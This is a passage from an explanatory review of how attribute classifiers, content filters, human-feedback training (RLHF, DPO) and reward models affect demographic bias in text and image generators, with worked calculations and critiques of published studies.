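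A second classifier helps only if it makes different mistakes, because one that misread the same pictures would also label 50% of the filtered set as women. If it had the same error rates but its errors were unrelated to the first classifier's, it would label about 40% as women, which is enough to show that something is wrong.

### Correcting for known error rates

A developer who knows a and b can solve the first formula for the true share:

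s = (ŝ − b) / (a − b)

In the example, this gives (0.258 − 0.10) / (0.98 − 0.10) = 0.18. Teo, Abdollahzadeh and Cheung proposed this correction in *On Measuring Fairness in Generative Models* (2023) and tested it on generated faces labelled by hand. Women made up 64.2% of the faces from the image generator StyleGAN2. A classifier with 97% average accuracy put their share at 61.0%, and the correction raised the estimate to 63.8%. With a weaker classifier, the correction raised the estimate from 53.2% to 63.6%.

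Teo and colleagues argue that errors of this size cast doubt on some published improvements, such as a relative gain in fairness of 2.35%, which is smaller than the 4.98% relative error they measured with the same classifier. Their argument seems a little too strong. If a and b are the same for both models, the difference between their reported shares is the true difference multiplied by (a − b), so a good classifier would shrink the gain only slightly. The doubt is more serious if the bias correction also changes how easy the faces are to classify.

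A developer can also use the same error rates to correct the filter. In the lawyer example, a developer who wants 50% women would set the label target to 73%. This takes about 2.8 generations per accepted picture, almost the same as with a perfect classifier.

However, the true share of women cannot exceed 68%, their share among pictures labelled "woman", whatever the label target. If women made up 7.4% of the base model's output, that maximum would be 44%, and no label target could produce equal shares with this classifier.

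A developer should also correct the estimate before filtering, or measure the filtered set with another classifier, because filtering changes the classifier's error rates. The filter keeps every man the classifier labeled as a woman and discards most of the other men, so the share of men with the wrong label rises from 10% to 24%. Applying the original error rates to the filtered set would give an estimate of 45% women, still far above the true 34%.

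Teo and colleagues also compute a 95% confidence interval by applying the correction to both ends of the interval for ŝ. This treats a and b as exactly known, but in practice they are estimated from a validation set. If the true b were 8% instead of 10%, the corrected share would be 19.8% instead of 18%. An error of that size is tolerable in the lawyer example, but for a group with a 1% share it would be larger than the share itself.

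The method handles only two groups. With more than two, the classifier's error rates form a matrix C, where C_ij is the probability that a member of group j gets label i. If s is the vector of true shares, the classifier reports ŝ = Cs, and inverting C recovers s. If the classifier often confuses two of the groups, the inversion greatly magnifies sampling error in their estimated shares.

### Error rates of current classifiers

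Overall accuracy is a poor guide to how well a classifier will balance a model. The table uses error rates that Teo and colleagues measured for three gender classifiers on photographs of celebrities. The last two columns show the true share of women, calculated with the formula above, after a developer balances each classifier's labels to 50/50.

| Classifier | Women labelled men | Men labelled women | Result from a base share of 18% | Result from a base share of 1% |
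|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyer example | 2% | 10% | 34% | 5% |
| CLIP | 0.2% | 2.5% | 45% | 14% |
| ResNet-18 | 5.3% | 1.7% | 47% | 18% |
| VGG-16 | 19.9% | 8.1% | 36% | 5% |

CLIP has the highest average accuracy, but ResNet-18 gives slightly better balance because it labels fewer men as women. When women start at 1%, none of the classifiers comes close to an even split.

*Evaluating Fairness of Machine Learning Models Under Uncertain and Incomplete Information* (2021) points out that the most accurate attribute classifier doesn't always give the most accurate estimate of bias in an audit. Errors in opposite directions can cancel. If a classifier mislabelled 10% of the male lawyers and about 46% of the female ones, it would report exactly 18% women, the true share for this model. But it would work very badly as a filter, because balancing the outputs by its labels would produce only 32%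 women.

Classifiers trained only on photographs also do worse on generated faces. Chen and colleagues trained one version of their classifier on the photographs in FairFace and another on a larger mixture that included AI-generated portraits. The first version identified gender correctly on 87.2% of generated faces, and the second on 97.9%. The second version got gender, age and race all correct on only 90% of faces. The test faces came from the same eight generators that supplied the training portraits, so accuracy may be lower on faces from other generators.

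Race is harder to classify, and the errors are uneven across groups. Onoda and colleagues tested their CLIP-based classifier on 500 photographs from each of five racial categories, and it labelled 212 of the 500 White faces as Latino. A developer who balanced outputs using those labels could fill much of the Latino share with people most viewers would call White. FairFace's own classifier correctly identified 83% of the White people in photographs where it detected a face, compared with 52% for CLIP.

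Thirugnana Sambandham and Schön (2026) report much better figures in *Spatially Gated Demographic Steering for Debiasing Multi-Person Text-to-Image Generation*. They generated images of groups with prompts such as "a group of three Black women" and used the prompt as the correct label for all 1,832 faces. FairFace classified race correctly 95.7% of the time and gender 99.7% of the time. CLIP was about as accurate, and DeepFace scored 87.7% for race and 92.7% for gender.

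These faces were probably easy to classify, because a prompt for a Black woman tends to produce someone who clearly looks like one, whereas a prompt for "an accountant" can produce a face that is hard to classify. The test also covered only four racial categories. Thirugnana Sambandham and Schön left out Middle Eastern and Latino people because classifiers often confuse them with other groups, and Chen and colleagues merged the two into "Others" for similar reasons. Both choices raise the reported accuracy, partly by removing the people the classifiers misjudge most.

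Classifiers of other traits can also have unequal errors. *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* (2026) reports that an attractiveness classifier was wrong on 23% of female faces and 9% of male ones, but argues that classification error is unlikely to fully explain its main results. For example, four of its eight image models produced no young Black women at all, and the other four averaged 1.3%, although the separate shares of young, female and Black faces implied about 5%. To explain a gap that large, the classifier would have to misclassify most of the young Black women it was shown.

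### When evaluators disagree

FairFace, CLIP and DeepFace agreed almost perfectly on the race and gender of the prompted faces, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.94 for both. (Alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.) Onoda and colleagues found much less agreement on race in pictures of people in various occupations, where the prompts didn't mention race. They compared CLIP, FairFace and a vision-language model, which answers questions about images. For the base model's pictures, Cohen's kappa, a similar measure for two raters, was only 0.37 to 0.45.

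The three evaluators disagreed most about images that FairFace labelled Indian or Latino. All three agreed on only 14% to 26% of these, compared with 53% to 80% of the images it labelled White, Black or Asian. The measured shares of Indian and Latino images depend heavily on which evaluator is used.

Even for gender, the measured balance can depend on the classifier. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium had a gender Fairness Score of 0.99 with CLIP, which is an almost exactly even split, and 0.82 with FairFace, which is a split of about 59/41. On images from another generator, FLUX.1-dev, the two classifiers' gender labels matched about 98% of the time, so an evaluator that works well on one model may not work well on the next.

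The researchers' main result held when other evaluators measured it. They trained with CLIP's labels, and the Fairness Score for race rose from 0.42 to 0.66 according to CLIP, from 0.49 to 0.77 according to FairFace and from 0.29 to 0.64 according to the vision-language model. It also rose from 0.28 to 0.70 on the images where all three agreed, but this is weaker evidence because it excludes most of the Indian and Latino faces. When the researchers changed a training setting to strengthen the search for rare groups, the score kept rising according to CLIP after it had levelled off according to the other two.

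Raw agreement rates can be misleading when one group dominates. *Aligned but Stereotypical?* (2025) compared the labels of different vision-language judges and found 82% agreement in one comparison and 91% in another, with the same overall trends in bias. But two judges that each labelled 90% of people as White would agree 82% of the time even if their labels were unrelated. Kappa and alpha correct for this chance agreement.

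*From Preferences to Prejudice* (Cai, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) compared the judgments of vision-language models with those of people. Single models were often unstable on generated videos, so the study took a majority vote of three. On 400 videos, the vote matched the majority of human annotators 99% of the time for gender and 83% for ethnicity. The bias scores barely changed when the study used only the videos on which people and models agreed. However, the annotators were checking whether each video matched the group named in its prompt, which may be easier than labelling a person without a hint.

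### Filters for harmful content

Developers also use classifiers to remove toxic, violent or sexual material. These filters change demographic shares whenever they remove a larger fraction of one group's material than another's, even though they have no target for those shares. If a filter removes a fraction r₁ of the first group's outputs and r₂ of the second's, it multiplies the ratio of the first group's outputs to the second's by (1 − r₁)/(1 − r₂).

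A filter can remove a much larger share of one group's text than another's. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) studied C4, a large collection of web pages for training language models. Its creators had removed every page that contained a word from a blocklist. This removed 42% of documents in African American English and 6.2% of those in White-aligned English, so the ratio of the former to the latter fell by 38%. Developers would presumably want some of these pages removed, so the removal rates include correct removals as well as errors.

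A trained toxicity classifier can make the same kind of mistake. If the people who labelled its training data often marked African American English as offensive, the classifier learns to treat features of the dialect as signs of toxicity. In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (2021), Xu, Pathak and colleagues applied several detoxification methods to GPT-2 and found that the methods made the model worse at handling African American English and text that mentioned minority groups. They traced the failures to accidental correlations in the toxicity datasets.

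Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) reached a similar conclusion in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*. They also found that after strong detoxification, human raters often disagreed with the classifier about the texts it still scored as toxic. Part of the reason is that as detoxification makes toxic texts rarer, false flags make up a larger share of all flags. Suppose a filter catches 90% of toxic texts and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones. If the share of toxic texts falls from 10% to 1%, the share of flags that are false rises from a third to about 85%. These mistaken removals fall mostly on the dialects and topics that the classifier misjudges.

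Commercial filters still have this problem. In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) sent five million queries to five widely used moderation services, including those of OpenAI, Google and Amazon. The services often relied on identity terms such as "black" to predict hate speech. They flagged too much counter-speech, reclaimed slurs and content about Black, Jewish, Muslim and LGBTQIA+ people. They also missed a lot of hate speech that used coded language, which left the same groups less protected.

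### DALL-E 2's training data

OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 Pre-Training Mitigations* (2022) describes this problem in unusual detail. Before training its image generator DALL-E 2, the company used classifiers to remove violent and sexual images from the data. It set the filters to remove too much rather than too little, reasoning that teaching a model new material later is easier than making it forget.

For the prompt "a ceo", a model trained on the unfiltered data produced more men than women, while a model trained on the filtered data produced men almost exclusively. OpenAI suggested two causes, either of which would make the filter remove more pictures of women: the original data may have shown women in sexualized contexts more often, and the classifiers themselves may have been biased.

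The captions supported this explanation. Filtering reduced the frequency of the word "woman" by 14% and of "man" by 6%. That lowered the ratio of women to men by less than a tenth, which seems too little to remove nearly all the female chief executives. Either the filter removed some kinds of pictures at a much higher rate than average, or training exaggerated the shift.

To correct this, OpenAI reweighted the remaining images, much as Choi and colleagues weighted biased training data. It used a classifier to compare the filtered dataset with the unfiltered one, and gave more weight to images that resembled those the filter had removed. After reweighting, the frequencies of "man" and "woman" were each within about 1% of their original values.

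Reweighting returns the data to its original proportions, which were already skewed towards male chief executives. It can't restore a kind of picture the filter removed completely. It also gives extra weight to the pictures of women that the filter kept, so if the filter had removed harmless pictures of women at the beach, the remaining women would appear in a narrower range of settings than before.

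### Thresholds and human audits

A developer can also give each group its own threshold. Suppose a toxicity filter scores texts in two dialects, and the scores for toxic and harmless texts in each dialect follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1. Toxic texts average 2 in both dialects, while harmless texts average 0 in the first and 1 in the second. If the filter removes every text that scores above 1.5, it wrongly removes 7% of harmless texts in the first dialect and 31% in the second.

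Raising the second dialect's threshold to 2.5 lowers its false positive rate to 7%. But the filter then misses 69% of the toxic texts in that dialect, up from 31%, and many of the people who read those texts may speak the dialect. No threshold gives the second dialect both of the first one's error rates, because the scores separate its harmless and toxic texts less well. Matching both rates would require a better classifier. The filter also has to identify the dialect before choosing a threshold, and a dialect classifier makes errors too.

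Human audits don't rely on the classifier. In the lawyer example, a few hundred accepted pictures, chosen at random and labelled by people, would easily be enough to tell 34% women from 50%. Estimating the classifier's error rates takes more work, especially for rare groups. An auditor has to look through about 10,000 outputs to find 100 examples of a group that makes up 1% of them.

People's judgements can also be biased. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) found that annotators were less likely to call a tweet in African American English offensive when told its dialect. An audit of a toxicity filter should therefore include people who know the dialect, or it may repeat the errors in the filter's training data.

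## Human-feedback training and bias in language models

Human-feedback training uses people's judgements to change the model itself. InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI published in 2022, made this a standard way to train language models. When told to be respectful, InstructGPT wrote fewer toxic texts than GPT-3, but it did no better on two tests of social bias.

### From comparisons to a trained model

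The usual pipeline has four steps:

1. The developer fine-tunes the model on instructions paired with good answers.
2. The model writes several answers to each prompt, and raters choose between them. Their choices are the preference data.
3. A reward model learns to give higher scores to the answers that raters preferred.
4. Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely, with a penalty for moving far from the starting model.

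The third step usually assumes that a rater's chance of preferring answer y₁ to answer y₂ depends only on the gap between their rewards:

P(y₁ preferred) = σ(r(y₁) − r(y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

When two answers have equal rewards, the reward model predicts a 50% chance that a rater will prefer either one. The predicted chance that the rater will prefer the higher-reward answer is 60% when the rewards differ by 0.41 and 75% when they differ by 1.10. For each pair, training lowers the loss −log σ(r(y_w) − r(y_l)), where σ is the logistic function, r is the reward, y_w is the answer the rater preferred and y_l is the other one.

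The fourth step maximizes

E[r(y)] − β · D(p_θ ‖ p),

where p_θ is the model in training, p is the base model (in practice, usually the one from step 1) and β is the strength of the KL penalty. At the optimum p*, shifting a little probability from one answer to another can't raise the total. That requires r(y) − β log(p*(y)/p(y)) to be the same for every answer, which gives

p*(y) = p(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z.

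*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) includes a proof that this optimum is unique.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model. Solving the formula for the reward gives r(y) = β log(p*(y)/p(y)) + β log Z. The last term is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it cancels out of the gap between them. The model in training can therefore take the place of the reward model, and the loss for each pair becomes

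−log σ( β log[p_θ(y_w)/p(y_w)] − β log[p_θ(y_l)/p(y_l)] ).

This is ordinary training on a fixed dataset and does not require generating new answers. With unlimited data and perfect training, it would reach the same optimum as reinforcement learning.

### How raters' tastes change group shares

The optimum of human-feedback training is a tilted distribution, as in calibration, but the weights come from raters' preferences instead of a target share. A rater who compares two stories about lawyers can't tell from them that 82% of the model's lawyers are men.

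Suppose raters prefer a story about a woman to one about a man 60% of the time, and gender is the only thing that affects their choice. The reward gap is then ln(60/40) = 0.405. With β = 0.1, a typical setting, training multiplies the odds of a story about a woman by exp(0.405/0.1) = 1.5¹⁰, or about 58. If the base model wrote equal numbers of each, the trained model would write about 58 stories about women for every one about a man. In general, if raters prefer one group's outputs with probability q, training multiplies that group's odds by (q/(1 − q))^(1/β).

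| How often raters prefer the story about a woman | Factor on the odds (β = 0.1) | Women's share, from a base of 50% | Women's share, from a base of 18% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.017 | 1.7% | 0.4% |
| 50% | 1 | 50% | 18% |
| 52% | 2.2 | 69% | 33% |
| 55% | 7.4 | 88% | 62% |
| 60% | 58 | 98.3% | 93% |

To raise the share of women in the lawyer stories from 18% to 50%, raters would have to prefer the stories about women 53.8% of the time. If their preference were one percentage point higher or lower, the result would be about 60% or 40% women. A developer would need about 2,500 comparisons to measure the preference with a standard error of one point. A larger β would make the outcome less sensitive (at β = 1, a 60% preference would turn even odds into 60:40), but it would also weaken the effect of the raters' other preferences.

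This sensitivity helps reduce portrayal bias. If raters prefer a respectful portrayal to a demeaning one 75% of the time, the odds in favour of the respectful one rise by a factor of 3¹⁰, or about 59,000. The demeaning version nearly disappears, and the developer doesn't have to define "demeaning" in advance. But if raters don't notice a stereotype, the versions with and without it get the same reward, and the stereotype stays as common as before.

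*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* concludes that the KL penalty prevents collapse onto a few outputs, because every output that the base model can produce keeps a probability above zero. The probabilities do stay above zero, but they can become very small. With a penalty weight of β = 0.1, an 80:20 preference turns even odds between two outputs into more than a million to one.

### Balanced preferences and DPO's collapse

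If raters choose the woman's story and the man's story equally often, the reward gap is zero and the weight is 1. The base model's odds then don't change, so perfectly fair raters don't correct distributional bias, and 18% women remains 18%.

Strictly, this holds only if stories within each group have equal rewards. The exponential weights the best outputs most heavily, so training increases the share of a group whose stories vary more in quality. Suppose rewards are normally distributed with the same average for both groups, but a standard deviation of 0.2 for men's stories and 0.1 for women's. Each group's stories would win half of the comparisons with the other's, yet at β = 0.1 the men's odds would rise by a factor of 4.5, and women's share would fall from 18% to about 5%.

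This makes the failure of DPO in the steering-token experiments puzzling. The training pairs favoured neither gender, and the answers were too short to differ much in quality. At the optimum, the model should have kept its original odds, but for each occupation it gave the same gender every time. The tendency to settle on a single best answer, which Jiang and colleagues blame, can't be the full explanation, because these data contained no best answer. The cause probably lies in the training process.

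One possible cause is that the DPO loss barely penalizes drift. With balanced pairs and β = 0.1, the average loss is 0.693 when the odds are unchanged and only 0.724 when they drift from 1:1 to 148:1. The dataset may also have contributed. It had 100 wordings of the question per occupation and apparently only one pair for each wording, so the preferences were balanced across wordings but not within any single wording. Jiang and colleagues tested neither explanation.

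*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that the objective of maximizing average reward itself pushes a model towards a single outcome, and that the KL penalty only opposes this pressure and needs careful tuning. The argument doesn't apply directly to DPO, which has no separate step that maximizes a reward.

Jiang and colleagues' other results also suggest unstable training. Without its calibration loss, their own method collapsed on the British occupations but stayed close to even on the American ones. When DPO trained the same models on full stories, the gender shares hardly changed, as the formula predicts. The study shows that DPO can collapse on short answers even when the preferences are balanced, but it involved no human raters, reward model or reinforcement learning, so it doesn't show that ordinary human-feedback training would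 do the same.

### What reward models prefer

Real preferences are rarely balanced, so it matters which outputs reward models have learned to score higher. In *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026) tested 27 models, 16 of them dedicated reward models. One test, StereoSet, pairs a stereotyped and an anti-stereotyped continuation of the same text.

Skywork-8B, a popular reward model, favored the anti-stereotyped version in 57% of pairs about race and 60% of those about religion. It favored the stereotyped version in 64% of pairs about gender and 58% of those about professions. These opposite tendencies nearly cancelled out in its overall score. The gender result was typical. Of the 16 dedicated reward models, 12 significantly favored the gender stereotype, and none significantly favored the opposite.

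A second test, WinoGender, swaps the pronouns in sentences about occupations, and it gave different results. Skywork-8B scored the male version higher in 73% of pairs, while Eurus-RM-7B scored the female version higher in 65%. ArmoRM-8B showed almost no gender preference, yet it had the strongest preference for gender stereotypes on StereoSet among the five models that Ghazaryan and Dönmez studied closely. The two tests measure different things, so a reward model can score "he" and "she" equally in a sentence about a job and still give higher scores to text that describes women as gentle.

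These percentages measure how often one text scores higher than the other, not by how much. The effect on a trained model depends on the size of the reward gap relative to β, and Ghazaryan and Dönmez didn't train any models with these rewards. The results also depend on wording. With an explicit instruction to complete the text, Skywork-8B's preference for male versions fell from 73% to 61%.

The other 11 models in the study had been trained with DPO, and the researchers scored them by their implicit reward, which measures how much that training changed each text's probability. For gender and professions, their scores clustered near zero, meaning that DPO had favoured the stereotyped version about as often as the anti-stereotyped one. This suggests that DPO did little to reduce or increase these stereotypes.

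Reward models can also favour particular dialects. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) compared reward model scores for texts in African American Language and White Mainstream English. The models matched human preferences 4% less often on the African American Language texts and frequently gave them lower scores. They also favoured replies in White Mainstream English, even when the user had written in African American Language.

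In *The Dialect Tax*, Yang (2026) found a less consistent pattern in ten reward models. Each model scored the same correct answer to a reasoning problem written in standard English and in African American English. Eight of the ten gave significantly different scores, but the differences were small and their direction depended on the task. On average, the models scored standard English higher for algorithm problems and African American English higher for logic and planning.

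Mire and colleagues' finding is more worrying for training than Yang's. Yang varied only the dialect of the question, and a bonus or penalty that applies to every answer to a question cancels out of the optimum. A lower score for answers written in a dialect doesn't cancel, because it applies to only some of the possible answers to the same question.

### Dialect bias before and after training

The 2024 study by Hofmann and colleagues introduced the standard test of dialect bias in language models. It gives a model a text in African American English or standard American English, followed by a phrase such as "He is", and compares the probabilities the model assigns to different traits or jobs as the next word. Among existing models, those with human-feedback training appeared to have the strongest bias on this test. But the models differed in many other ways, so the comparison couldn't show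 whether feedback training was the cause.

Barnhart, Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning to What?*, therefore trained models themselves and tested them before and after. They started with Meta's Llama 3 8B and used preference data that Anthropic had collected for helpfulness and harmlessness. They compared three methods:

- DPO
- ORPO, a similar method that doesn't need a reference model
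- RLOO, a form of reinforcement learning that samples several answers to each prompt and compares each one's reward with the average of the others

Their association score for a trait t is the average of

log[ p(t | African American English text) / p(t | standard English text) ].

A positive score means the model links the trait more strongly with African American English. Barnhart and colleagues measured this on tweets paired with standard English versions with the same meaning, and again on unrelated tweets. In a third test, which measured overt bias, they named the racial group in the prompt instead.

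Before training, Llama 3 linked both very favourable and very unfavourable traits with African American English, and neutral ones with standard English. None of the three methods changed this pattern much. Overt associations changed more, but in every model the five traits most strongly linked with African Americans were unfavourable on average.

The table shows how DPO changed the trait scores. The first number is the average change, and the second is the standard deviation of the changes across traits.

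| Model and training | Dialect, same meaning | Dialect, unrelated tweets | Race named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, DPO | 0.175 ± 0.031 | −0.026 ± 0.201 | −0.365 ± 0.232 |
| Llama 3, supervised fine-tuning and then DPO | 0.053 ± 0.005 | 0.044 ± 0.005 | −0.032 ± 0.005 |
| Mistral 7B, DPO | 0.044 ± 0.003 | −0.028 ± 0.007 | −0.116 ± 0.029 |
| Llama 3, DPO on African American English data | 0.157 ± 0.020 | 0.257 ± 0.079 | 0.007 ± 0.014 |
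| Llama 3, DPO on half-translated data | 0.106 ± 0.020 | 0.143 ± 0.038 | −0.091 ± 0.019 |

The average change reveals little about prejudice because it reflects "intelligent" and "lazy" rising or falling together. The standard deviation is more informative, since the pattern of bias can change only if some traits shift more than others. With DPO alone, the overt associations shifted unevenly (standard deviation 0.232), while those in the same-meaning dialect test shifted by nearly equal amounts (0.031). The contrast with the overt associations is weaker for the unrelated tweets (0.201).

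Supervised fine-tuning before DPO made all of these changes much smaller. Barnhart and colleagues conclude that it "calcifies" a model's biases, but the figures seem to cover only the DPO stage, so the fine-tuning may already have altered the associations. The second row is more realistic because most developers fine-tune first.

They also tried more training, two other preference datasets, and about 75,000 of Anthropic's examples that GPT-3.5 Turbo had translated into African American English. Training on the translated data moved the average scores towards African American English but didn't change the overall pattern. In nearly every model, less prestigious jobs were still more strongly linked with African American English in the test on unrelated tweets.

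The formula predicts roughly this negative result. Anthropic's raters chose between more and less harmful answers, and hardly any of their choices would have depended on what an answer implied about a dialect's speakers. Translating both answers in a pair doesn't add information about which implications raters would prefer. Barnhart and colleagues acknowledge that preference data about such biases is scarce and hard to write, because covert bias is by definition unstated. They also trained only a small set of added weights, so training all the weights might have changed more.

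Meta's own chat version of Llama 3, which had far more feedback training, came closest to treating favourable and unfavourable traits alike. Barnhart and colleagues argue that it had acquired a new bias, since it linked nearly all the traits with standard English. That seems harsh, because the listed traits are only some of the words that could come next. All of them can become less likely after a dialect text without any judgement of the speaker. The chat version's result may be evidence that extensive feedback training helps.

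### Explicit and implicit bias after alignment

Other studies compare explicit bias, measured by asking models about stereotypes directly, with implicit bias, measured by word-association tests. In *Explicit vs. Implicit*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.2 models with one and three billion parameters by DPO on Anthropic's harmlessness data and tested them every 100 steps. Explicit bias fell to nearly zero, while implicit bias stayed within a narrow range.

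In the implicit test, a model receives a sentence with two blanks, such as "___ relates to good as ___ relates to bad", and fills them from a shuffled list of names from two groups. The answer counts as stereotyped if both names match the stereotype. In the explicit test, the blanks already contain the groups, and the model outputs its level of agreement with the sentence. Agreement counts as a stereotyped answer.

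Zhao and colleagues also tested six finished chat models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Their implicit scores for gender and occupation were between 0.73 and 1.00. For race, implicit scores were between 0.27 and 0.46, and explicit scores were at most 0.01.

The implicit and explicit scores have different neutral points. A model without stereotypes would get an implicit score of 0.50 if it picked one name from each group at random, or 0.28 if it picked any two names from a list with five from each group. The race scores are therefore no evidence of racial stereotyping, although they look much worse than the explicit scores. The scores for gender and occupation are well above chance, so they do show bias. But the explicit test may not measure bias here, since a model could agree that nursing relates to women because of labour statistics.

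The results for Llama 3.1 405B also complicate the claim that alignment removes explicit bias. Zhao and colleagues report an explicit bias score of 0.03 for the base model and an average of 0.21 over six categories for the chat version. The implicit bias score was about 0.72 for the base model and averaged 0.68 for the chat version. Most of the gap between the two kinds of bias was therefore present before any feedback training.

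In *Aligned but Blind*, Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) concluded that alignment makes implicit bias worse. They gave the base and chat versions of Llama 3 70B matched prompts about the words "black" and "white". When asked directly, the base model agreed with stereotypes of Black people 49.6% of the time and the chat model 8.1%. In an association test, where 50% would be neutral, the base model linked "black" with negative words, guilt or weapons in 64.1% of cases and the chat model in 91.4%.

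However, when the researchers replaced "black" and "white" with names such as DeShawn and Jake, the chat model scored 38.5%, which is on the anti-stereotyped side of neutral. When they stated that the words meant colours, it scored 93.6%, close to the 91.4% in the original test. The model was apparently reading "black" as a colour, and the word has many negative uses in English. The original score is therefore poor evidence about how the model treats Black people.

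Sun and colleagues interpret this as a form of race blindness, in which the chat model's safeguards don't activate because it fails to represent race. To support this, they copied the internal activations from a prompt that was clearly about race into the association test on the smaller Llama 3 8B, which lowered the score from 97.3% to 71.2%. This shows that the model's answer depends on how it interprets the word "Black", but a similar confusion may not be common in real requests, where the context usually makes it clear whether the word refers to a person.

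Both studies also had their models always give the most likely answer, so a model that favoured the stereotype by only 51% to 49% would produce it every time. The scores therefore measure how consistently a model leans in one direction, and can greatly overstate how strongly it leans.

In *Redirected, Not Removed*, Kumar, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tested seven newer models, including GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, with about 45,000 prompts. They used seven tasks, from direct decisions about people to filling in blanks and continuing stories. The prompts covered nine kinds of bias: gender, race, religion, caste, class, health, accent, politics and country. Their Stereotype Score is the share of answered prompts in which the model chose the stereotyped option, so 0.5 is neutral.

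Their figures only partly support their conclusion that alignment suppresses bias on explicit tasks but leaves it in place on implicit ones. On the most explicit task, in which models chose a person for a role or resource, models refused 16% of the prompts but had a Stereotype Score of 0.98 on the rest. On sentence completion, an implicit task, the score was lower, at 0.82. GPT-5.4-mini scored 1.00 on the explicit task and 0.57 on the implicit one, the opposite of the expected pattern. Claude Haiku 4.5 fits the conclusion better, with a score of 0.16 on another explicit task, judging which of two scenarios was more plausible.

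The refusals show a clearer effect. Models refused 13.6% of prompts that paired a negative description with a choice of racial groups, but only 3.4% when the description was positive. For caste, the rates were 8.7% and 1.0%. A model might refuse to say which caste is "polluted" and still answer that Brahmins are "pure". This could happen if raters penalized insults and overlooked flattering stereotypes, but the study can't confirm that cause because it tested only finished models, with no comparison before and after training.

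Kumar and colleagues also found that stereotyping was generally stronger where fewer public tests exist. Caste, which has one test, had an average score of 0.73, compared with 0.61 for race, which has seven. But gender, which has eight, scored 0.65, the same as country, which has one. The overall pattern is still consistent with developers collecting more preference data on the biases that public tests measure.

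### Bias in ordinary conversations

The best evidence for human-feedback training comes from tests closer to normal use. For *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (2024), OpenAI generated replies to the same real requests for users with typically male and typically female names. GPT-4o then judged whether the differences between the replies reflected a harmful stereotype. The rate of harmful stereotypes was below 0.1% on random chats and below 1% on specific tasks for every model tested except the older GPT-3.5 Turbo. Rates were highest in open-ended tasks such as writing a story.

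OpenAI also compared models before and after the later stages of training, which include reinforcement learning, and found that these stages reduced harmful gender stereotypes in every task it selected. Because a user's name is an indirect cue, this is evidence that feedback training does more than teach models to avoid openly biased statements.

The main limitation is the use of GPT-4o as the judge. Its ratings correlated well with human ratings for gender (0.86), less well for stereotypes about Black users (0.67) and poorly for stereotypes about Hispanic users (0.34), so the low rates are most convincing for gender. Another limitation is that the study measured how replies change with the user's name, so a chatbot that described every lawyer as male to all users would get a perfect score.

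These results make word-association tests doubtful predictors of what most users will see, but they don't make the tests useless. A company that used a chatbot to screen applicants could reproduce, on a large scale, the dialect bias that Hofmann and colleagues found. To check for this, a developer should test the screening task itself with matched applications that differ only in dialect or name.

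Feedback training may also make models better at reducing their own bias when asked. Zhao and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Ganguli and colleagues in which this ability improved with more feedback training.

General preference data may contain too few examples of bias. BiasFilter, the best-of-N method described earlier, used only about 4,000 pairs of responses to train its reward model, which suggests that a small dedicated dataset can help. A developer could use the same pairs for DPO or reinforcement learning, which would avoid generating extra candidates for every answer. To reduce dialect bias, the dataset would also need pairs in which the user writes in the dialect and the two replies differ in how they treat that user.

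## Human preferences, reward models and bias in generated images and video

Many developers of image and video generators also use human-feedback training, in which raters compare images made from the same prompt. Cai and colleagues looked for gender and ethnic bias in the raters' choices, the reward models and the tuned video generators. Developers often tune video generators using reward models for still images.

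### What the raters chose

The human choices came from two public datasets. For HPDv2, annotators ranked images from ten generators. For Pick-a-Pic, anonymous users of a web app typed their own prompts and clicked on the image they preferred. Cai and colleagues selected images of 42 everyday actions, such as baking, driving and praying, and kept the pairs with a man in one image and a woman in the other. HPDv2 had usable pairs for 26 actions, and annotators preferred the image of the man for 18 of them. In Pick-a-Pic, users preferred the image of the woman for 11 of 18 actions.

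These counts are weak evidence of a general preference. If raters ignored gender and each action were equally likely to lean either way, a split at least as uneven as 11 to 7 would occur 48% of the time, and one at least as uneven as 18 to 8 would occur about 8% of the time.

White people were the largest group in both datasets, at 43% of HPDv2 and 40% of Pick-a-Pic. Cai and colleagues describe them as the most preferred group, but these figures appear to be shares of the dataset, not how often images of White people won comparisons. If 43% of the candidate images show White people, raters who ignore race will choose a White person about 43% of the time. Some groups hardly appeared, such as Southeast Asian people, who made up 1.4% of HPDv2 and 0.2% of Pick-a-Pic, which gives a reward model few examples to learn from.

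### From choices to scores

The study then tested three reward models: HPSv2.0, trained on HPDv2; PickScore, trained on Pick-a-Pic; and HPSv2.1, whose training data is unreleased. All three started as versions of CLIP, so CLIP's scores give a baseline before preference training.

The image generator FLUX made 100 test images for every combination of action, ethnic group and gender. The reward models scored each image against a prompt that left out the gender. On average, CLIP scored images of women 0.07 standard deviations higher than images of men. HPSv2.0 scored men 0.60 higher, while HPSv2.1 and PickScore scored women 0.10 and 0.12 higher.

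Only HPSv2.0's average gap differed significantly from CLIP's. Training on HPDv2 therefore seems to have created a strong preference for men, but PickScore's slight preference for women may have come from CLIP.

The ethnicity scores don't follow the datasets. White people dominate HPDv2, yet HPSv2.0 gave them the lowest scores of the seven groups.

Since all the test images came from FLUX, the scores could partly reflect how well FLUX draws each group. *Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference* (Xu, 2026) shows how misleading generated images can be. Xu changed only the skin tone in each image and compared the scores from several models, including the LAION-Aesthetics Predictor, which developers used to select training images for early versions of Stable Diffusion. On generated faces, this predictor gave clearly higher scores to darker skin, and choosing the highest-scoring of four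 candidates made the selected skin about one step darker on a six-step scale. On photographs of 210 real people, it gave higher scores to lighter skin, but the difference was much smaller and selection no longer had a significant effect on skin tone.

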